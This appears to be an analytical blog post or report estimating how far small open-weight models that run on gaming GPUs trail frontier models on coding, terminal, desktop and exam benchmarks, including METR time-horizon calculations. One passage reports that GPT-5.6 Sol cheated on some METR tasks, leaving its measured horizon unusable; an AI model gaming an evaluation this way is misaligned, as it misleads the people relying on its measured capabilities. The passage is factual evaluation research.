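| 60 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (61.4), 29 Sept 2025 | Qwen3.6-27B (63.9), 22 April 2026 | 6.8 |
| 70 | Claude Opus 4.6 (72.7), 5 Feb 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B (84.3), 14 Aug 2026 | 6.3 |
| 75 | GPT-5.4 (75.0), 5 March 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B (84.3), 14 Aug 2026 | 5.3 |

Another small model, Meta's Muse Glimmer-30B, scored 65.9 on the same card, two points above Qwen3.6-27B and just below the 66.3 that Anthropic announced for Opus 4.5.

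At 80 percent the lag is probably shorter still. GPT-5.5 scored 78.7 percent when OpenAI released it in late April 2026. If no public model had scored higher by then, the frontier passed 80 percent less than four months before Qwen3.8-27B did.

Qwen3.8-27B therefore did pass Opus 4.6 on desktop tasks, as reported. Its 11.6-point lead is too large to be due to chance, and only very large differences in setup could erase it. Qwen also reports that its model leads on AndroidWorld, a test of operating a phone, by 81.9 to 62.0. On terminal tasks, however, Opus 4.6 has stayed ahead of every small model for ten months.

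Neither of the two tests above is Alibaba's, so the results contradict one user's complaint on Qwen's discussion page that Qwen3.8-27B beats Opus 4.6 only on Alibaba's own tests. A stronger complaint on the page is that Qwen set the model to think at its highest level by default, which raises scores but takes more time and tokens. As a reply pointed out, Qwen compared it with Opus 4.6 at maximum effort as well, so the setting doesn't favor the small model. But a home user who picks a faster setting may see lower scores.

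The main weakness of the desktop record is that Qwen measured all of its own scores. On Terminal-Bench, an outside evaluator scored the same model 14.6 points lower than Qwen did. If Qwen3.8-27B dropped as much on OSWorld-Verified, it would score about 70, just behind Opus 4.6. A drop that large seems less likely on desktop tasks, where evaluators usually limit the number of actions, so running slowly doesn't lower a model's score.

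### Why small models caught up faster on the desktop

The lags on the two tests are similar at lower scores. At 60 percent, small models trail by 5.1 months on the terminal test and 6.8 on the desktop test, and at 70 percent they trail by 6.3 months on both. The lags differ more above 70 percent. Small models passed 80 percent on the desktop test in August, but they have stayed below 75 percent on the terminal test since that month. The same percentage doesn't represent the same difficulty on both tests, so Opus 4.6 is a better common reference. Small models matched it on the desktop test in about six months and have needed more than ten on the terminal test.

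The April version of Qwen's 27B model needed more than good image understanding to match Opus 4.6 on desktop tasks. It beat Opus 4.6 on all six general image tests where Qwen lists both, including by 78.4 to 66.0 on questions about scientific charts, but trailed it by 8.8 points on desktop tasks. It probably needed more practice at choosing and carrying out actions. Good image understanding may still be necessary, because an agent has to read the screen before it can click on anything. Between April and August, Qwen's 27B model improved from 28.9 to 65.7 on BabyVision, a test of visual reasoning, and gained 20.4 points on OSWorld-Verified.

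Small models may still trail at the terminal because they recover poorly from errors. Most of the failed Qwen3.6-27B attempts that zhiyuanhusf examined ended with the model declaring the task complete. Many of its solutions ran but gave the wrong output. In about a quarter of the failed tasks, its work passed at least 70 percent of the individual checks. The model could have saved some of these attempts by testing its work more carefully. There is no matching analysis of Opus 4.6, so the larger model may fail in the same way, only less often.

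The number of steps looks like a weaker explanation. Those failed attempts commonly stopped after 25 to 27 of the 100 steps allowed. The model stopped because it treated the task as finished, so a higher limit would have helped little. Longer tasks could still be harder for small models because errors compound.

Training on recorded or automatically checked work raises terminal scores. Ornith-1.0-35B learned in training to improve both its scaffold and its solutions. It scored 64.2 on version 2.1, compared with 52.5 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is the same size. The gain did not carry over to DeepSWE, where the Ornith Team lists the model at zero.

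Gains from training can also depend on the time limit. zhiyuanhusf tested versions of Qwen3.6-27B with extra reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. These versions beat the original under the benchmark's time limits, but scored about the same when given twelve times as long, at 58 to 60 percent. The extra training may mostly have taught the model to finish sooner. None of this explains a longer lag at the terminal, where developers can generate and check practice tasks automatically. Qwen also hasn't published evidence that recorded desktop sessions caused its August gain.

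Some of the difference may come from what frontier developers focus on. Qwen3.5-27B scored 64.2 on AndroidWorld, ahead of the 62.0 that Qwen reports for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only weeks earlier. A small model is unlikely to have caught up with the frontier's best effort that quickly. Anthropic may have put less work into phone tasks than into programming. If the same is true of desktop tasks to a lesser degree, small models had lower frontier scores to match there.

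## The lag measured by length of task

The same percentage on two tests can reflect very different levels of skill. METR's time horizon avoids this by putting every model on one scale, the length of task it completes half the time. By that measure, large open-weight models trailed the frontier by three to seven months between the end of 2024 and November 2025. As of October 2026, METR's log of results had no entries later than May and included no models that run on consumer GPUs. Any figure for consumer GPUs is therefore inferred from larger models or from other tests.

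### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. Typically about four professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which gives a slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For example, times of 1, 2 and 4 hours give 2 hours.

Some tasks have no usable human times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR relied on an expert's estimate of the time for 29 percent of the 228 tasks in version 1.1, the current version. These estimates are most common among the longest tasks. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

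The 50 percent horizon, written h50 below, is the h of the success curve in the first section, and b is the steepness of that curve. METR reads an 80 percent horizon off the same curve. At that length the odds of success are four to one, which gives

h80 = h50 / 4^(1/b)

When b is 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons, 15 and 54 minutes, are close to that ratio. Those of DeepSeek-R1-0528, an open-weight model, are 3.8 and 31 minutes, which differ by a factor of eight. Its success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer, so it fails more short tasks than one would expect from its 50 percent horizon.

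METR estimates an interval by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and runs, and refitting the curve each time. The 95 percent interval is 28 to 89 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and much wider for later models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval is wide because the model solved most of the tasks, and few are long enough to show where its success rate drops to half.

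These intervals leave out the uncertainty in the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added it, which widened the intervals by 14 percent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

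### The open-weight models METR measured

METR tested six DeepSeek and Qwen models in the first half of 2025, then added gpt-oss-120b in August and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November. The table matches each model with the first frontier model whose 50 percent horizon was at least as long. All horizons are in minutes and come from the first version of the task suite. The lags are in whole months because the horizons are too uncertain for anything finer.

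| Open-weight model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | First frontier model at that 50% horizon | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 7 June 2024 | 2.2 | 0.4 | GPT-4 (5.4), 14 March 2023 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19 Sept 2024 | 5.2 | 0.9 | GPT-4 (5.4), 14 March 2023 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 Dec 2024 | 18 | 3.9 | o1-preview (22), 12 Sept 2024 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 27 | 4.3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version (29), 22 Oct 2024 | 3 |
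| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 24 March 2025 | 23 | 5.3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version (29), 22 Oct 2024 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 31 | 3.8 | o1 (39), 5 Dec 2024 | 6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 Aug 2025 | 45 | 7 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (54), 24 Feb 2025 | 5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 Nov 2025 | 58 | 12 | o3 (92), 16 April 2025 | 7 |

Some of these matches depend on small differences. If Qwen2.5-72B's horizon had been 12 seconds longer, it would have matched the November 2023 version of GPT-4, and its lag would have been 10 months instead of 18. DeepSeek-V3's horizon was 15 seconds longer than the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Counting those two as equal would double DeepSeek-V3's lag from three months to six.

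METR's intervals allow even larger changes. The interval for DeepSeek-R1-0528 runs from 13 to 64 minutes, which corresponds to a lag of one to 11 months. That range probably overstates the uncertainty, because the intervals describe how much a horizon might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and the models in this comparison largely faced the same ones.

METR may also have underestimated the DeepSeek and Qwen models. It spent about one working day adapting its scaffold to each, less than it had spent on some earlier models. A better scaffold might have produced longer horizons and therefore shorter lags.

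A reader of the May 2026 LessWrong analysis of open models put Kimi K2 Thinking at 58 minutes, on a par with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 58 minutes is correct for the first version of the suite, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet has 54 or 56 minutes, depending on the date of METR's table. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has 60 minutes on version 1.1, but louismegatron points out that this version has no results for Chinese models, so the 58 should be compared with the older figures. On those figures, K2 Thinking had passed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its match is o3, which makes the lag seven months. If the difference of two to four minutes is noise, K2 Thinking matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the lag is a little over eight months.

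The most recent models are slightly further behind on 80 percent horizons than on 50 percent horizons. DeepSeek-R1-0528, at 3.8 minutes, is more than eight months behind, since o1-preview had already passed that length in September 2024. K2 Thinking, at 12 minutes, is about eight months behind. But DeepSeek-V3-0324 has a shorter lag at 80 percent than at 50 percent.

According to louismegatron, Chinese models could match their closed rivals by trying each task twice. If attempts were independent and each had probability p of success, the probability of at least one success in two attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)². This equals one half when p is 0.29, so with b equal to 1, a second attempt would lengthen a 58-minute horizon to about 2.3 hours. The real gain must be smaller, because models fail some tasks on every attempt. The user also has to be able to tell which attempt worked.

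None of the eight models meets the hardware rule used here. The two Qwen models come closest. Each has weights that take 36 GB at 4 bits, and an 8-bit cache for 100,000 tokens and the software overhead bring the total to about 56 GB. Two RTX 4090s, the largest gaming cards on sale in 2024, together hold 48 GB. Either model would have fitted on them with half the context, and two RTX 5090s could hold it with the full context. Counting the Qwen models as consumer-GPU models gives lags of 15 and 18 months, but these lags come from a time when small models did very poorly as agents on any test.

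### Converting task length into months

A difference in horizons can be turned into a lag without looking up any release dates. Suppose the frontier's horizon is now H_F and doubles every d months. Then L months ago it was H_F / 2^(L/d). Setting this equal to the small model's horizon, H_S, and solving for L gives

L = d × log2(H_F / H_S)

K2 Thinking offers a test of the formula. When it came out, the frontier model was GPT-5, whose horizon of 138 minutes was 2.4 times as long as K2 Thinking's. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time that year at about 135 days. With these figures, the formula gives a lag of five and a half months, compared with almost seven by the calendar. Thirteen days after K2 Thinking came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a horizon of 173 minutes and raises the formula's result to seven months.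 A single frontier release can therefore change the result by more than a month.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a doubling time of 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in late 2026. A hypothetical small model with a one-hour horizon would need 4.75 doublings to reach 27 hours, which at 3.6 months each implies a lag of 17 months. But the frontier was near one hour in March 2025, 20 months before the paper was published, so the lag measured by date would be about 20 months.

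Most of the three-month difference comes from the doubling time. The frontier doubled 4.75 times in those 20 months, an average of once every 4.2 months rather than every 3.6. That matches METR's average for models released since 2023, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives as 129 days. The formula should use the average pace over the whole period the lag covers, because using the pace of a recent burst of progress makes the lag come out too short.

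METR also measured the two horizons on different tasks, the one-hour horizon on its original suite and the 27-hour horizon on new, harder tasks. Changing the tasks can shift a horizon by more than half. When METR switched from the first version of its suite to version 1.1, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, or 55 percent, while that of an early GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. If only the frontier model's horizon rose by 55 percent, the lag would grow by 2.3 months at a 3.6-month doubling time. An error that multiplies both horizons by the same factor cancels out, so measuring both models on the same tasks matters more than getting the human times exactly right.

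Sometimes the frontier model's horizon is too uncertain to use. Metavert describes METR's attempt in June 2026 to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. At the current doubling time, a small model with a one-hour horizon would trail by 13 months on the lowest figure and more than 29 months on the highest.

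Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem with the shorter tasks. On METR's tasks, difficulty for AI rises steadily with each doubling of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are factors of ten. The formula treats the two steps as equal, which makes it a poor guide to the early Qwen and DeepSeek models, most of which have horizons between 2 and 30 minutes. Lags counted from release dates depend only on which model reached a given horizon first, not on the size of each step. But that order is easier to get wrong between 2 and 30 minutes, because a slight difference in ability there moves the horizon by many minutes.

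### A rough estimate for gaming cards

The best indirect evidence for a small model comes from April 2026. K2 Thinking was the first open-weight model, and o3 the first frontier model, to score above Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If general ability carries over to METR's tasks, Qwen's time horizon was probably about an hour, near K2 Thinking's 58 minutes and below o3's. The frontier had reached that level 12 to 14 months earlier, so the lag would be about twice as long as on most of the coding and terminal tests.

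METR keeps many of its tasks private, which could explain part of that. The LessWrong analysis also found longer lags on private tests, and developers can tune a small model more easily for public tests than for private ones. But a general index measures agentic ability only roughly. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B may be better at programming than its overall score suggests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 was.

Small models have improved a lot since April. If their horizons also doubled every 3.6 months, an hour in April would have become about four hours by November. Estimating from the frontier's current horizon of 27 hours gives a higher figure, seven hours. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the frontier on a general index from Artificial Analysis. Small models took about four months longer than a large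 open-weight model to reach 48 percent on DeepSWE. Adding the two gives a lag of about seven months, or roughly two doublings at the current pace.

Both calculations are guesses, since the first extends a trend nobody has measured in small models and the second adds lags from two unrelated tests. But both put the time horizon of the best consumer-GPU models well above the one hour in the hypothetical case, and a horizon of a few hours is most plausible.

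### Why a steady lag can hide a widening gap

The formula can also be turned around to show how much shorter a small model's tasks are at a given lag:

H_F / H_S = 2^(L/d)

The table gives this ratio for two doubling times, the seven months that METR originally found for 2019 to 2025 and the recent 3.6.

| Lag | Ratio when horizons double every 7 months | Ratio when they double every 3.6 months |
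|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10.1 |

A small model that stays six months behind therefore falls further behind in task length as progress speeds up. When the frontier horizon is 27 hours, the small model's horizon would be about 15 hours at the old pace but 8.5 hours at the current pace. To keep the frontier horizon at 1.8 times their own, small models would have to cut their lag from six months to about three.

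Large open-weight models may have roughly halved their lag in months without getting any closer to the frontier in the length of task they can handle. If Raschka's 93-day lag on a general index also applies to long tasks, frontier models can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long at today's doubling time. At the old doubling time, a six-month lag would have given the same ratio.

For someone choosing a model for a long job, the ratio matters more than the lag in months. If the frontier model completes a task half the time and the curve has b equal to 1, a small model six months behind would complete the task 36 percent of the time at the old pace and 24 percent at the current one.

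## Whether the lag is longer on agentic tests than on exams

Published scores mostly show that the small models of 2026 that run on consumer GPUs have a shorter lag on agentic tests than on exam-style ones, contrary to the common suspicion that small models pass exams but fail at long tasks. The lag is longest on exams that demand a lot of factual knowledge. Small and open-weight models do fall further behind on private tests and on some new ones, which is easy to mistake for a weakness at agentic work.

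### The same models on both kinds of test

Qwen lists Qwen3.6-27B at 87.8 percent on GPQA Diamond and 24.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, and Qwen3.8-27B at 89.2 and 30.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already passed all four scores at its release on 18 November 2025, with 91.9 percent on GPQA Diamond and 37.5 on Humanity's Last Exam. The exam lags below count from that date and are minimums, because an earlier frontier model may have passed some of these scores. The agentic lags use the scores and dates from the coding, terminal and desktop records.

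| Test | Kind | Qwen3.6-27B, lag in months | Qwen3.8-27B, lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | exam-style | at least 5.1 | at least 8.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | exam-style | at least 5.1 | at least 8.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | agentic | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro | agentic | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (April), 2.1 (August) | agentic | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| OSWorld-Verified | agentic | 4.9 | under 4 |

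For Qwen3.6-27B, it is hard to tell from the table which lag is longer, because the minimum exam lag falls in the middle of the agentic lags. For Qwen3.8-27B, the exam lags are clearly longer than three of the four agentic lags. The exception is SWE-bench Verified, where flawed tasks and memorised answers distort scores near the top.

The agentic lags are less certain, though. The lag on SWE-bench Pro could be up to nine months, obscured by Qwen's corrections to the benchmark, and under Terminal-Bench's own time limits small models took 8.9 months to pass 50 percent. Under the least favorable reading of every agentic score, the lag is about the same on agentic tests as on exams.

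Qwen3.8-27B also compares better with individual frontier models on agentic tests than on exams. It overtook Claude Opus 4.6 on desktop tasks but is 2.1 points behind on GPQA Diamond and 9.2 behind on Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from March, scores 92.8 percent on GPQA Diamond, 57.7 on SWE-bench Pro and 75.0 on OSWorld, according to glia.ca. Qwen3.8-27B trails it on GPQA Diamond but leads on both agentic tests, one of them with corrected tasks. Opus 4.6 set its exam scores ten months ago, so small models trail those scores by at least ten months unless a newer one has caught up. Qwen4 35B A3B, which Artificial Analysis recommends over Qwen3.8-27B, may have.

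GPQA Diamond is weak evidence here. A difference of 2.1 points is about four of its 198 questions, and the standard error of a single run at this level is about two points. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the test from its index in September because frontier models had saturated it. MMLU-Pro doesn't help either, because Artificial Analysis removed it in January and no longer reports it. Humanity's Last Exam is not saturated. Claude Opus 5 scored 53 percent on it in July, so Qwen3.8-27B's deficit there is hard to attribute to a ceiling effect or to chance.

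Not every test of separate questions shows a long lag. Qwen3.8-27B beats Opus 4.6 by 90.3 to 88.8 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and by 79.5 to 62.5 on IFBench, a test of following instructions exactly. Neither test requires much specialist knowledge. The model therefore probably trails on Humanity's Last Exam because it lacks knowledge, and the exam format seems to matter little.

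Evidence for the other small models is thinner. HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence* summarises an April comparison by Artificial Analysis, in which Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39 on Artificial Analysis's index, close to GPT-5 at low reasoning effort. Qwen3.5-27B scored 42, level with GPT-5 at medium effort. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, about eight months before Gemma and six and a half before Qwen. The index mixed exams with agentic tasks, so these lags are weak evidence of the lag on either type of test alone. Inkling 2 Mini tied with Qwen3.8-27B on a later version of the same index.

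### The case for a longer agentic lag

The usual argument for a longer lag on agentic tests begins with compounding errors. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never repairs a mistake, it finishes a job of n steps with probability p^n. Over 50 steps, a model that gets 99 percent of steps right finishes about 61 percent of jobs, and one that gets 97 percent right finishes about 22 percent. Over 200 steps, the figures are 13 percent and 0.2 percent.

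Compounding widens the gap in scores but doesn't lengthen the lag. Suppose the small model reaches 97 percent per step today and the frontier was at 97 percent six months ago. Both models would finish 22 percent of the 50-step jobs, so the lag is six months whether we measure single steps or whole jobs. The agentic lag would be longer only if small models gained reliability at the steps of an agent's work more slowly than they gain accuracy on exam questions. Compounding isn't evidence that they do, though it explains why people notice the difference more on long jobs.

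Long agentic jobs may also strain a consumer card's memory, because the key-value cache grows as the job runs. Qwen3.8-27B adds to the cache by keeping its reasoning from all earlier turns by default. Users can turn this off, though Qwen says that keeping the reasoning helps an agent make consistent decisions. The memory limit affects people running the model at home, but it doesn't explain the gap between the model's published agentic and exam scores, because Qwen measured the coding scores with a context of 256,000 tokens.

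The most plausible part of the argument is about recovery. Exam questions rarely call for it, while an agent constantly has to notice that a command failed, work out why and try something else. If a model repairs a share r of its mistakes, its effective error rate per step is

(1 − p)(1 − r)

A model that gets 97 percent of steps right and repairs two thirds of its mistakes has an effective error rate of 1 percent per step. It finishes 61 percent of 50-step jobs, the same share as a model that gets 99 percent of steps right and repairs nothing. If small models are worse at repairing mistakes, they could match an older frontier model on exams and still do worse than it on long jobs.

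Some evidence suggests that small models are worse at catching and repairing their own mistakes. In most of its failed terminal attempts, Qwen3.6-27B marked the task complete with a wrong answer, and Ellis considers endless loops the worst trait of Qwen's local models. However, nobody has published comparable repair rates for a frontier model, and developers can train models to recover from mistakes. Cognition reports that SWE-2, which it built by training Kimi K3 further with reinforcement learning, runs programs to gather evidence and re-derives its conclusions when a user challenges them. Kimi K3 is far too large for a gaming card, so this result doesn't show whether such training would work as well in a small model. Checking also takes time, but Qwen warns that a lower reasoning setting can make an agentic task slower overall, because the model analyses too little, fails and tries again.

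However, tools make up for knowledge that a model lacks. A model can open a file to read how a function works, whereas on Humanity's Last Exam, without tools, it has to recall the answer or work it out. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 beats the same company's Claude Fable 5 by more than 100 rating points on each of two tests of office work with tools, even though Opus 5 has less factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis expected that difference in knowledge from the models' size classes.

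Qwen reports that a code interpreter raises Qwen3.8-27B's score from 65.7 to 85.6 on the visual reasoning test BabyVision, and from 83.7 to 90.2 on questions about scientific charts. Some agentic tests limit what tools can supply by cutting off the internet, which leaves the model with only the files it was given. Still, on public benchmarks so far, the help that small models get from tools seems to at least offset any weakness in recovery.

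### Public and private tests

In the May 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, open-weight models of any size trailed the frontier by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't download. The longer figure is not a good measure of the lag on realistic, agentic work, because only one of the eight private tests, METR's time horizons, is clearly agentic. Two of the others are sets of research mathematics, two are abstract puzzles, and the rest are trick questions, questions about long stories, and machine-learning programming. Terminal-Bench, which is agentic, is in the public group.

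The analysts also split their data by type of ability. Reasoning tests had the longest lag, but all three were private, so the split couldn't separate the two explanations. The most recent open-weight model on METR's test, Kimi K2 Thinking, trailed by seven months. That is slightly less than the usual lag on private tests, whereas we would expect a longer lag if agentic work were the cause. However, this is only one model, and it is now old.

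An earlier case shows how much the lag can depend on the test. DeepSeek's R1 matched o1-preview on several tests within months, but not on the private test WeirdML. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that after 11 months no open-weight model had matched o1's advance.

The most likely reason is that developers tune models to public tests, either deliberately or by training on similar tasks. Epoch AI has warned that developers of small open models do this more than others. If the extra lag of about four months on private tests also applies to consumer-GPU models, a public agentic lag of five to six months would become nine or ten months on private agentic tests. That is closer to the lag of a year or so for a small model on the Epoch Capabilities Index in April. However, this estimate extrapolates from much larger models, and the exam lag would grow by a similar amount.

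### Old and new tests

Models with similar scores on an old test can have very different scores on its successor. Terminal-Bench 4 has 66 tasks, which are harder than those in version 2.1 and cover a wider range of fields, including hardware and media. Its developers also revised the time and computing allowances. Cognition published scores on both versions in September 2026.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
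|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4 | 55.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9 | 57.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8 | 37.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4 | 20.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3 | 21.5 |
| SWE-1.7 | 81.5 | 7.6 |

Kimi K3 trails Claude Fable 5.1 by 3.1 points on the old version (about three of 89 tasks) and by 34.3 points on the new one (about 23 of 66). Both versions are agentic and public, so the wider gap can't be explained by differences between agentic tests and exams or between public and private tests. Small size can't explain it either, because Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters.

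Scores are closer together on version 2.1 partly because every model solves nearly 90 percent of the tasks, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. Comparing odds, the ratio of successes to failures, allows for this ceiling. If the two tests differed only in difficulty, the ratio between two models' odds would stay about the same. Fable 5.1's odds are 1.4 times Kimi K3's on version 2.1 and 4.6 times on version 4, so the ceiling alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Faulty tasks that every model fails could also bring the old scores closer together. Moonshot may also have trained Kimi K3 on work much like the old tasks.

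Fable 5.1 isn't quite a fair comparison for Kimi K3 because it was newer. GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in July, when Moonshot published its paper on Kimi K3. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ by half a point on version 2.1 and by 15.8 points on version 4. Artificial Analysis ran the test itself and got 39.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52.0 percent for Fable 5.1, close to Cognition's figures.

Open-weight models can still do well on new tests. Grok 4.6, a closed model, does slightly worse than Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench 4. Kimi K3 is also a point ahead of Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE, a 2026 test, and only 6.7 points behind it on FrontierCode 1.1, Cognition's test of work on code repositories. Something about Terminal-Bench 4 in particular separates these models.

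Models that run on gaming cards seem likely to score poorly on Terminal-Bench 4. SWE-1.7 solved only about five of the 66 new tasks, even though it scored 81.5 on version 2.1, well above Qwen3.8-27B's 73.0. Measuring the lag in months would require Terminal-Bench 4 scores for the frontier models of 2025 and early 2026, most of which developers stopped promoting before the test appeared. Until someone tests those models, a very low score could mean a lag of six months or of eighteen.

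### From 52 to 20 on one index

Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in August. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, called the score "truly astonishing", noting that it tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and came within a point of an open-weight model with 1.7 trillion parameters. By November, Artificial Analysis had replaced most of the tests, and the same model with unchanged weights scored 20.

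Qwen's lag in August was probably either 5.3 or 3.7 months, depending on whether GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 was the first closed model to reach 52. In June, yaroslavvb found that GPT-5.4 was the first to reach 51. GPT-5.5 scored 55 on the version used in June, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and an update in August moved most models by less than a point.

The November lag is much harder to estimate, because Artificial Analysis no longer shows a current score for older frontier models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.4 (Xhigh)* still gave GPT-5.4 an estimated 39 in late October, about when the index was changing again. Unless the last changes halved that score, the frontier had passed 20 by March 2026 and Qwen's lag is at least 5.3 months. If Opus 4.5, from November 2025, would also score 20 or more, the lag is at least 8.7 months. The lag probably grew with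 the new tests, but the increase may be anything from almost nothing to several months, and the 32-point fall doesn't narrow that range.

The shift towards agentic work can explain at most 10 points of the 32-point fall. In August, agentic tests (office tasks, terminal work and simulated bank customer service) made up half of the index. In November they made up 60 percent, going by the weights in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Moving a tenth of the weight to agentic tests would lower a score by the full 10 points only if the model got everything right on the other tests and everything wrong on the agentic ones. At least 22 points must therefore come from harder tests within the two groups.

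Many of the new tests were harder versions of the ones they replaced. Terminal-Bench 4 replaced 2.1 in September. In October, Artificial Analysis replaced Humanity's Last Exam with a selection of 1,000 questions, kept only the hard part of a physics test, and added FrontierCode 2.0, on which failing any blocking check scores zero. Private tests rose from about 20 percent of the index's weight to 45 percent by late September. The weight of a factual-knowledge test also rose a little, which hurts small models. All three contrasts changed at once, so the index can't separate their effects.

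Other models' scores fell too. GPT-5.6 Luna, which tied with Qwen in August, fell from 52 to 38 on the late-September version, and the 1.7-trillion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from 53 to 36. Claude Opus 5, the leader in August, fell from 63 to 51. But the scale didn't simply shrink. The median for open-weight models with 4 to 40 billion parameters, which Artificial Analysis gave as 9 in August, was 11 on the later index, although the group of models had changed. Raschka (2026) warns that differences between scores from different versions reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. For comparisons over time, Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index, which estimates ability across its tests in much the same way as Epoch's index.

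### Reports from people who use small models

People who run these models every day tend to trust them less than one would expect from their public scores. Ellis, whose small company sells infrastructure software, wrote in June 2026 that a local Qwen model had paid for its graphics card within two or three months. Ellis still couldn't trust it to run unsupervised and left most of the work to Claude and Codex. The company writes distributed systems in Go, while SWE-bench Verified consists entirely of Python repairs, so a good score there may be a poor guide to how well a model handles the company's code.

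The dates in Ellis's account fit the benchmarks quite well, even though the account sounds like evidence for a long agentic lag. Ellis says that sometime between November 2025 and January 2026, Claude Opus became good enough for many developers to hand over all their coding to it. A small model that fell short of that standard in June was at least five to seven months behind, which is about the same as the lag on the coding and terminal tests. Ellis was also writing two months before Qwen3.8-27B came out, and used a workstation card with far more memory than a gaming card.

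In a comment in May, a developer with access to both Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.6-27B gave a different reason for sometimes choosing the smaller model. The developer said it automates the boring parts but needs such close supervision that they keep understanding the code.

When Qwen3.8-27B came out in August, a user in the discussion thread *Bench maxed* dismissed the complaint about its long default reasoning and called the first 12 hours with the model "life changing". Twelve hours is too short to find out how a model behaves on work nobody checks. None of these users ran the same jobs on a frontier model from six months earlier, which they would need to do to measure a lag. Their reports are better evidence that small models still need watching than that the lag is longer on agentic work than on exams.

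## Whether the lag is shrinking

On agentic tests, small models have trailed the frontier by about six months since the spring of 2025, with no clear trend. But the make-up of that lag has changed. In 2024, nearly all of it was the wait for any open-weight model to match the frontier, and a small one followed within weeks. By 2026, large open-weight models were catching up sooner, but small models needed several more months to match them.

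### Open-weight lag and size lag

For each of three scores on coding tests, we know when the frontier model reached it, when a large open-weight model first matched it, and when a model running on one gaming graphics card first did.

| Test and score | Frontier model | Open-weight model of any size | Consumer-GPU model | Open-weight lag in months | Size lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 70 | Claude Sonnet 4, 22 May 2025 | KAT-Dev-72B-Exp, Oct 2025 | Qwen3.5-27B, late Feb 2026 | about 4.5 | about 4.5 |
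| SWE-bench Verified, 75 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 Sept 2025 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, 16 Feb 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B, 22 April 2026 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| DeepSWE, 48 | GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | Kimi K3, 27 July 2026 | Inkling 2 Mini, 20 Nov 2026 | 3.1 | 3.8 |

The middle dates are the least certain. Kimi K2.5 came out three weeks before Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and may have passed 75 percent first, which would make the size lag at that score almost three months. GLM-5.2, a large model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, may have passed 48 percent on DeepSWE before Kimi K3 did. An error in a middle date moves months from one part of the lag to the other without changing the total. The size lag also depends on the hardware rule. KAT-Dev-72B-Exp just fits on two RTX 5090s, so someone with two of those cards had no size lag at 70 percent.

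### How far large open-weight models trail

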